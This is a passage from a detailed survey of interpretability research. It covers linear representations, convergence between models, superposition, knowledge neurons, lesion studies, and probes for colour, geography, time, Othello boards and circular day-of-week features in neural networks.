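In the 2023 model LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, plurals, translation from English to French and the relation of countries to capitals, but not for the relation of wholes to parts. They also found that separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Golechha and colleagues replied, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening, a rescaling that gives the data equal variance in every direction, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The parallel steps from king to queen and from man to woman are therefore better evidence of conceptual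 structure than the right angles, since by chance those steps would be nearly perpendicular too.

The method also requires concepts that come in opposing pairs. The concept of the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart, yet other researchers have found a direction for it with a sparse autoencoder. Park and colleagues later extended their account to categories such as mammal and animal, which don't come in such pairs.

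### Why training might produce parallel steps

Under the softmax formula, the choice between queen and king depends on a direction, but the choice between woman and man may depend on a different one. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the two directions might be the same. In the paper's simplified model of text, every word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A text settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open.

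The first reason concerns texts that leave gender open. Suppose that the model has learned to give a female word the same odds over its male counterpart in all of them, regardless of the other concepts. Then

x · (g(queen) − g(king)) = x · (g(woman) − g(man))

for every such text. The two steps can differ only in directions perpendicular to all these activation vectors, so apart from those directions they are parallel. The condition holds if the concepts are independent. It fails if, for instance, texts mention kings more often than queens but women as often as men, and Jiang and colleagues themselves think it too strict for real language.

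Their second reason concerns texts that settle gender, and it depends on how networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts that reduce a measure of error. Suppose that a text requiring a female word gives x = (1,1), that one requiring a male word gives x = (−1,1), and that the step from a male word to its female counterpart is (a, b). The log-odds of the female word are a + b in the first text and b − a in the second. Training should raise the first and lower the second, and a simple measure of the remaining error is

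e^−(a+b) + e^(b−a) = e^−a (e^b + e^−b).

Increasing a always reduces this error, and for any a, the error is smallest when b = 0. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing a and shrinks b towards 0. If the king–queen step starts at (0,1) and the man–woman step at (0,−2), both end up pointing along (1,0). Jiang and colleagues prove that the steps for a concept become parallel in this way, but their proof keeps the activation vectors fixed and covers only this part of the training problem. In simulations that trained everything, linear representations appeared even when the concepts depended on one another in random ways. LLaMA-2 also matched some of the theory's predictions.

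Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs by Park's and Jiang's groups apply only to the last layer, where the model multiplies activations by output vectors. Researchers who use linear probes and steering usually get their best results in the middle layers, and several of the known non-linear representations are in the last layer. So the theory best explains linear structure in a layer where the evidence for that structure is not the strongest. Lee and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

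Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived exact solutions for a hidden layer, though in a much simpler network. They consider two concepts, shape and colour, and measure how nearly the step from circle to square is the same for red and blue objects. Their score is the cosine between the two steps,

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If size is treated as the second concept, the rectangle of cat, dog, car and lorry can give either extreme value of α. In layouts A and B, the step from cat to car is the same as the step from dog to lorry, so α = 1 for the step from animal to vehicle. In layout C, the two steps are opposite, so α = −1. Layout B shows that α can be 1 even when similar concepts aren't close together.

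Yang and colleagues split the difference between squares and circles into a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses with colour. Let ν be the strength of the reversing part divided by that of the constant part, calculated separately for the inputs (νₓ) and for the outputs the network has to learn (νᵧ). At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

If the network must output shape and colour as separate labels, νᵧ is 0 and α reaches 1, however jumbled the inputs are. But if νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = ¼, α reaches only ⅓. A probe trained on red objects transfers less well to blue ones when α is low. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, a transfer error of about 2% at α = 1 would rise to about 25% at α = ⅓ if the separation and spread of the blue examples stayed the same.

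These solutions apply to a two-layer linear network whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to deeper networks, where they found that depth increases α, and to some non-linear ones. They proved that the non-linear functions they studied lower α, and they found the same pattern in the open models DINOv3 and Gemma 4. When they trained a deep image network on pictures of simple shapes, α didn't rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. Approximate offsets that vary with the data are more realistic than the perfectly parallel steps that earlier theories predicted, and they are enough for many uses of steering and probes.

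### What would count against the hypothesis

Most researchers rely on the weak form of the hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could refute it. It claims only that some features are linear, so finding one that isn't doesn't contradict it. Read literally, it is also too easy to confirm, because one good example makes it true. It gives no reason to expect the next feature, or the same feature in the next model, to be linear. Yet many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors on features that nobody has tested.

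Research on a model trained to play the board game Othello shows that a linear probe's success can depend on how a feature is defined. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers instead trained probes to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, a probe in the fourth of seven layers reached 99%. Ownership is linearly readable in that layer but colour is not, so the claim that the model "represents the board linearly" is ambiguous unless it specifies which property is represented.

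Lee and colleagues propose that each claim about representation specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the set of inputs. If h(x) is the activations at that location, a feature y(x) is linearly represented there when some matrix W and vector b let W·h(x) + b predict y(x) with an average error no larger than a tolerance ε fixed in advance. The separate claim that the model uses the representation requires that intervening on it change the output in the corresponding way.

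This makes each claim testable, but it removes most of the hypothesis's structural content. The first condition is that a probe works, and the second is a causal test like those of Harding or Geiger and colleagues. Neither requires the step from king to queen to match the step from man to woman. A researcher can add this requirement by specifying the pairs and the inputs on which the steps should agree, which makes it as refutable as any other claim.

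### Convergence between models

If activations reflect real relations among things, then networks trained separately should end up with similar relations among their activations. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. This is a claim of second-order isomorphism between two networks. Photographs that are close together in an image model should have captions that are close together in a language model, though the activations for a photograph need not resemble those for its caption.

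Huh and colleagues' main measure is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this measure ignores distances as long as the neighbours are the same, although Huh and colleagues' idealised theory implies that the distances agree too.

The choice of measure matters even for the rectangle. Layouts A and B share no nearest neighbours, because cat is next to dog in one and next to car in the other. They score 0 with k = 1, but they are identical under a measure that ignores linear changes of coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that such a permissive measure can become useless with real networks, because it may fail to distinguish any two models with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Requiring all distances to agree is so strict that models of different designs will generally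 fail. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true without specifying which differences between models count.

Larger models can also seem to converge when they haven't. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations. Deeper models can score higher too, because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and there are 144 pairs for two 12-layer models but 2,304 for two 48-layer models. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling how inputs were paired, recalculating the score, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry. Image and language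 models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances to those neighbours.

They conclude that networks converge only on which items are near each other, which they call the Aristotelian hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this restriction to neighbours goes too far. It tests scale and distance separately and finds that relations converge across the whole space as well as locally, but that convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement in distances. Both papers therefore support a weaker version of second-order isomorphism, in which models share relations such as nearness but not exact distances.

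Agreement between models is still only indirect evidence about concepts. Models may agree because they reflect the same reality or because they learned from similar data. If two image models place huskies next to wolves because both animals appeared in snow in the training photographs, the models agree, but neither reflects the fact that a husky is a dog.

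## Do concepts have their own neurons or components?

If each concept has its own part of the network, some parts should respond to one concept and little else, and disabling such a part should impair that concept more than disabling a comparable part does. Researchers have found many parts that come close to responding this selectively, but the evidence that disabling them impairs the concept more is much less consistent.

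### Units that match a concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used their method of matching units with labelled image regions to test whether single units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. An earlier study had reported that both looked equally interpretable. If so, an "airplane" unit would be one arbitrary direction among many that happen to suit a human label.

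They randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, in AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to classify scenes. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees would change the activations for a lamp from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and those for a bed from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), so the second unit would no longer distinguish them. The next layer can undo such a rotation, so the network classifies exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

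Training had therefore aligned concepts with units far more often than chance. This is likely because the network applies its fixed function to each unit separately, which makes the axes matter during training. The test also shows that accuracy doesn't require this alignment, since the rotated layer carries the same information. The labels were only roughly right. Among the units people found interpretable in this layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels.

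In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) used a much stricter standard, calling a unit local only if its activation was higher for every member of a category than for any non-member, or lower for every member. In small networks that sorted artificial patterns into ten categories, usually no more than 10% of the hidden units qualified.

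The number of local units depended heavily on how Gale and colleagues trained the networks. Dropout, a common technique, disables randomly chosen units during training. Networks trained without it had about 18 local units on average, while those trained with 90% of units disabled at a time had about 74. Gale and colleagues suggest that local units offer some protection against this noise, because disabling other units doesn't affect a category that has its own. Local units became rare when the output layer already had one unit per category, and they disappeared when the members of a category had too little in common.

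### Disabling selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on their most selective units. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for dogs scores 1. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In convolutional networks, they did this for a whole feature map, which is one detector repeated across the image.

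In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage disabling it did (a correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so disabling more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, disabling selective units was no more harmful than disabling less selective ones.

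However, Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the network's overall accuracy, whereas the separate-carrier claim concerns a single class. If ImageNet's classes are equally common, a unit whose removal made every dog of one breed unrecognisable, and changed nothing else, would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would look unimportant despite being a perfect carrier. This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where losing one class could lower accuracy by ten points. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or stripes.

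When many units match the same concept, as 37 did for "airplane", this redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting follow-ups to the 2018 study. One confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity seemed to be beneficial when the researchers disabled units cumulatively. In another, by Ukita, disabling the units most selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than disabling less selective ones.

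Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged class selectivity, instead of damaging a trained network. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results showed that networks do not need class-selective units, and that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted images. So a unit may respond reliably to dogs even though the same network could have learned to recognise dogs without such a unit.

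### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim about BERT, that a few neurons express a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They searched its feed-forward layers, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, which contain 36,864 units in all. For each unit, they raised the activation from 0 to its normal value w and added up the effects on the probability P of the correct answer:

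score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0).

By elementary calculus, a unit's score equals the fall in probability when that unit alone is set to zero. The method kept units that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the prompts that expressed the fact in different words.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons for their high activations instead, zeroing lowered the probability by about 1.5% and doubling also lowered it, by about 1.3%. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no knowledge neurons.

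Much of this follows from how Dai and colleagues selected the neurons. They found about four per fact because they adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. Zeroing the neurons lowers the probability of the answer because they chose neurons that have this effect. The size of the effect is more informative, but a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.43, which may leave Dublin as the most probable answer. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of the neurons found for Dublin probably relate more to capitals in general.

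A separate test avoids the circularity. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and hid a word or name in each. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact and the answer was hidden, and 0.019 when the sentence mentioned only the first part, such as Ireland. The neurons therefore respond to something about the fact, or at least about the way people usually phrase it.

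In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the same procedure on grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". The procedure found one neuron shared by the two singular words and another by the two plural ones. Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities but had little effect on which word was more probable. The patterns also followed superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use that don't fit into linguistic or factual categories, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

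Finding a neuron for the plural is consistent with concepts having their own neurons or components, and could even count as another example. But if the procedure for finding neurons works equally well for a fact, a grammatical feature and a common phrase, its success doesn't show which of these the neurons represent.

Later work has paid more attention to side effects. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares methods by how much they suppress the target knowledge and how much other knowledge they preserve. Neurons chosen by Pan's earlier method did the least harm to other knowledge but were also less effective at suppressing the target. Both measures are needed because a method that chose neurons with no effect would leave all other knowledge intact.

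### Three features in two units

Superposition explains why so few neurons have a single job. A layer can store more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly and few of them are active at once. In the smallest example, two units store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

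| Active features | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two readings are −0.5 instead of 0, but the next layer can correct this by treating negative readings as 0. When two features are active, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in both cases. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as when none are.

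The first unit varies with all three features, and the second varies with features 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 stand for, say, baseball and legal contracts, the second unit is a polysemantic neuron. Rotating the axes can't give each feature its own unit, because there are three features and only two units. If there were only two features, at right angles to each other, a rotation could give each its own unit.

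Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, infer from superposition that attempts to localise a concept in a specific part of a network will typically fail. This conclusion is reasonable if the parts are neurons, but too strong if directions also count as parts, because each of the three features has its own direction.

Directions in superposition still overlap. Setting the first unit to zero removes the direction of feature 1. This erases feature 1, but it also lowers the reading of feature 2 or 3, when either is active alone, from 1 to 0.75. The loss of 0.25 is the square of the cosine between the two directions. A direction can therefore represent just one concept even if removing it slightly damages others, and a researcher has to judge whether the damage is greater than the overlap would produce.

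Real layers have thousands of units, and much more room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many features fit if a linear probe has to recover the strength of each one to within a fixed error ε. For m features, of which at most k are active at a time, a number of units proportional to

k² log m

is enough, and at least about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) are necessary, again up to a constant factor.

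The squared term comes from interference. The probe for one feature also picks up a little of up to k others, so each of these contributions has to stay below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d, which is small enough only if d grows with k². By the first formula, going from a thousand features to a million doubles the number of units needed, while doubling the number of simultaneously active features quadruples it. A suitable non-linear method could read the features from only about k log(m/k) units. Storing features as directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read them, even when the activations contain all the information.

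Garg and colleagues also show that each feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. In one example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet two well-chosen probes read both perfectly. A network therefore has ample room to give every concept its own direction. Whether trained networks do this, and for concepts that people would recognise, is an empirical question.

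### Damage to larger components

A concept might also have its own larger component, such as a layer or a group of units. In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) looked for such components in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL, using about 120,000 statements in 34 categories. They added noise to the model's processing of a statement's subject, restored the activations of one layer at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered.

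Related categories of animals gave similar results across layers, but the categories did not each have their own layers. Restoring feed-forward layer 5 and attention layer 27 had the strongest effects both for facts about the digestive system and for facts about car brakes. The analysis included only the 20–23% of statements that the model could complete. At this scale, the important layers seem to be shared by many kinds of fact.

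The "language network" that AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2024 is a more specific candidate, but the damage from zeroing its units doesn't necessarily mean that they specialise in language. The localiser used to select them may have picked some outlier neurons, whose activations are many times larger than their neighbours' on almost any input. Zeroing an outlier drastically changes a layer's output, whatever the neuron responds to, and a random sample of units would rarely include as many outliers. The localiser selects units by t-statistic, which large activations alone don't increase, but it doesn't exclude outliers either. A fair control would zero a random group of units with equally large activations, and would include tasks that don't depend on language.

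*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that lets a model perform a task when everything outside it takes its activations from a different input, rather than being set to zero. For subject–verb agreement, the original input might begin "The keys on the cabinet" and the other "The key on the cabinet". This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

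The study tested five models on five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, and five functional tasks, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for formal tasks had little in common with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if language had its own network. But they also had little in common with one another, so the models had no single formal network like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain. Still, circuits for formal tasks performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Perhaps formal tasks use similar computations carried out by different connections in these models.

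Results for theory of mind have depended on the stimuli. Jamaa and colleagues found no special role for units selected with ten stories per condition. *On Emergent Social World Models* reports causal evidence for such units using a much larger set of localisers, for which GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories or scenarios per condition about false beliefs, economic games, moral judgements and what speakers mean to convey. The study also combines conditions using a stricter method from neuroscience. Its main conclusion, presented as suggestive, is that models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what people mean beyond their literal words. If that is right, these units are a carrier for something broader than the name "theory-of-mind units" suggests.

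Neurologists have long inferred the functions of brain regions from the abilities patients lose. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied this approach to five models with about a billion parameters each. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero, then gave the models a test based on those for aphasia (loss of language after brain damage). Another language model checked 112,426 responses for symptoms. They compared attention and feed-forward components only within the same layer of the same model and at the same level of damage.

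Damage to feed-forward components caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention components. Feed-forward damage more often produced unclear or irrelevant text, while attention damage produced relatively more problems with fluency and the sounds of words. These differences were small, about two percentage points for unclear meaning, but they recurred across model families. Damage to early layers was more likely to affect grammar and meaning.

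All the symptoms on the test appeared, and no component was responsible for just one of them. The comparison therefore supports the view that components contribute to different abilities in different proportions. Roll and colleagues describe their lesions as a stress test rather than a measurement of what a component normally does. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing components in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Larger models may therefore have more redundancy, and single lesions may reveal even less about them.

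In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict the location of a stroke patient's brain damage from the patient's errors in naming pictures and completing sentences. They then damaged layers of a 13-billion-parameter language model, fed its errors into the statistical model, and compared the predicted damage with the actual damage in the five patients who made the most similar errors. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

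This result is weak evidence about where anything is located in the language model. The predicted brain damage and the choice of patients for comparison both depend only on the errors, so any system that made errors like the patients' could pass, regardless of which of its parts caused them. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the match doesn't imply shared mechanisms. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to others, but that the mixture and number of symptoms differed greatly between models and people.

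### Separation by design

The rotation of AlexNet showed that the same function can be computed with either aligned or jumbled units. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between networks that reached the same output in different ways. Each network draws one picture by computing a colour for every pair of coordinates, so each hidden unit's behaviour can also be displayed as a picture.

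Some of the networks had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly selected images they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the evolved networks, units tended to correspond to meaningful parts or symmetries of the picture, and changing a single weight could open and close a skull's mouth. The trained networks drew the same skull from fragments spread across many units, and changing a weight tended to distort several things at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". They suspect that it also occurs in large models and harms their ability to generalise, but networks that draw a single picture can't establish this. The comparison does show that networks can draw the same picture whether or not their units correspond to parts of the subject.

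Designers can encourage a network to develop separate parts during training. Seet and colleagues propose building hardware in which information travels less freely between nodes, so that each node has to do more by itself. They cite a training method by Liu and colleagues that penalises long connections between neurons. The method made small networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance.

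In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took a much larger network, an existing model for images, sound and text, and assigned each unit a position on a two-dimensional sheet. They then trained it further with an added objective that neighbouring units should respond alike. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, has clusters that respond preferentially to faces, scenes, speech and sentences, although this training used no category labels or brain data. Suppressing a cluster selectively impaired perception.

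The clusters differ greatly in how selective they are. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured this with d′, the gap in standard deviations between average responses to preferred and other stimuli. It was 1.39 for the language cluster, 0.36 for the face cluster and only 0.15 for the theory of mind cluster. Even in the face cluster, then, responses to faces and to other things overlap heavily. A version of the model trained without the spatial objective matched the response profiles of human brain regions about equally well. The objective seems mainly to have gathered similar units in one place, which makes them easier to find and disable together but doesn't give each concept its own units.

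## Do relations among activations match relations among concepts?

A layer can preserve one relation among concepts and lose another, as layout B did. Researchers therefore have to test each claimed match separately and intervene to check whether the network uses it.

### Colours and everyday objects

Colour makes a good test because psychologists have measured how alike different colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared these measurements with the activations for colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models. They chose the 18 words that Americans used most often to name 330 colour samples. They represented each word by the average position of its samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances correspond to perceived differences. They averaged each word's activations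 over the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", changing only the colour word.

They first used similarity analysis, measuring the match with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which the two spaces agree minus the share on which they disagree. For BERT's best layer, τ was 0.24, so the spaces agreed on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is probably real, but it is loose. It came mostly from broad groups. For example, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink in both spaces and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups did not match consistently. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored almost as high, at 0.23.

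A second test by Abdou and colleagues gave more impressive results, but they are harder to interpret. A linear map was trained to predict a sample's position in colour space, and for BERT the share of variance it explained was up to 0.76 higher than with shuffled colours. But a colour sample has no activations, so they averaged the vectors of the words people had used for it. If 60% of people called a sample green and 40% called it blue, its vector was 0.6 times the vector for green plus 0.4 times the vector for blue. A linear map can recover these percentages from almost any 18 word vectors with enough dimensions, and the percentages alone roughly determine the colour. The map could therefore score well even if the model's vectors for colour words were random. Using simple counts of which words occur near each other gave scores of 0.70 to 0.72. The first test is better evidence about the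 model's geometry, though neither test intervened on the model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested several relations in LLaMA3-70B. They showed the model some examples of definitions paired with words, then gave it a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activations from which it predicted the word. Using definitions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

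The match with human judgements was much closer than for colour words. Similarities between the vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText. Xu and colleagues also assigned each object to the category with the nearest average vector, which matched the human label 91% of the time, compared with 78% for FastText. The vectors also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 over 52 scales. The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. It matched their choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and a ceiling of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other. Its errors were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which a model can learn about only from descriptions.

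These are the same relations as in the rectangle of cat, dog, car and lorry, tested on far more concepts. Xu and colleagues also found that models did better on tests of language and reasoning when the relations among their vectors were more similar to those in LLaMA3-70B (a correlation of 0.83). Larger models with more training data tended to have both more similar relations and better results, so the correlation doesn't show that the relations caused the better results. Xu and colleagues didn't test for this by changing the activations, and they caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

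### Places and dates

Some relations, such as "north of" between towns and "earlier than" between historical events, can be established without asking people for their judgments. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed names of places, people and works of art to the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations for each name. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the positions of places around the world and 84% of the variance in the death years of historical figures. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, they explained only 36%. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones.

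Gurnee and Tegmark point out that such a probe might itself create the map. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn from its training examples to add France's latitude whenever the direction for France is active, and Sweden's latitude whenever the direction for Sweden is active. It would then put Sweden north of France even though the activations don't represent which country is farther north.

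To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then used it to predict where those places are. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so a random guess would score 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, because features for larger regions, such as continents, could produce the same result. The evidence is stronger for time. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

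They also intervened on a single time-related neuron in the smallest model. Its activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works of art and entertainment. They gave the model prompts about a song, film or book that ended with "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different values was enough to change the decade the model predicted.

A linear probe for latitude and longitude uses two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Positions along these directions can preserve the geographic layout even if overall distances between activations do not. The activations varied most along directions that separated types of names, such as books from songs, so two works from the same year may lie far apart. The homomorphism holds for "earlier than" if the corresponding relation among activations is "further along a probe's direction", but may fail if it is "closer together".

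Even a perfect probe for longitude misses how close places are across the 180° meridian. Two islands at 179° east and 179° west can be neighbours, but as numbers their longitudes differ by 358. *More than Correlation* (2023) instead tested probes trained to reduce the geographical distance between predicted and true positions. These probes also had low errors for cities outside their training data, in the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

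### Othello and the choice of concepts

A failed match can mean that the researcher tested the wrong concepts. In the board game Othello, each move has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or an image of the board. Non-linear probes used its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% according to Goldstein and Levinstein. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

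Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the difficulty came from the labels, since linear probes succeed when these are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Some arithmetic shows how both results can be true of the same layer. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

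| | Black to move (p = 1) | White to move (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | black | white |
| Yours (m = −1) | white | black |

A piece is black exactly when m × p = 1. If the layer has one direction for m and another for p, the black pieces occupy two opposite corners of a square and the white pieces occupy the other two. This is layout C, with black and white in place of animals and vehicles. No line can separate the colours, so distinguishing them requires a non-linear probe, which can multiply m by p.

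*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the original model. Linear probes reached 74.5% accuracy for colour (black or white) and 98.6% for ownership. The first figure is mostly misleading as a measure of colour, since a probe that detects only which squares are occupied gets all the empty squares right. The study found that the placement of pieces alone could explain the linear probe's accuracy for colour.

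Changing the concepts after a test has failed is risky, because some description will eventually fit almost any pattern. For Othello, there are two good reasons to accept the new description. First, the rules are the same for both players when they are written in terms of one's own and the opponent's pieces, so a model needs to learn them only once. Second, when Nanda and colleagues added vectors to the activations to turn a piece from "mine" into "yours", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner take this as showing that the represented board causally determines the model's output. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, without an intervention, the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves.

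Later studies suggest that this holds in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that interventions had similar effects in a model with half as many layers, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that different models learn closely matching features of the board.

These interventions confirm only that changing the owner of a piece on a given square is roughly the same step in activation space whatever the rest of the board looks like. They don't test, for instance, whether neighbouring squares have similar directions, so the activations need not resemble a board.

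### Why a week needs a circle

Some concepts have relations that no single direction can preserve. The days of the week are an example, because Sunday is next to Monday just as Monday is next to Tuesday. Suppose we could place the seven days on a line so that neighbouring days were always closer together than days that aren't neighbours. Seven points on a line have only six gaps between them, but the week has seven pairs of neighbours, so at least one pair would have a third day between them. That day would be closer to each of the two than they are to each other, so it would have to be a neighbour of both. This is impossible, because no three days are all neighbours of one another.

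Spacing the days equally around a circle solves the problem. If the radius is 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between days one step apart, 1.56 between days two steps apart, and 1.95 between days three steps apart. Every comparison of distance matches the calendar, so this is a second-order isomorphism for closeness in the week. The circle also preserves "so many days later", because moving forward one day is always a turn of 360/7, or about 51, degrees.

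Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, each for a small part of it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

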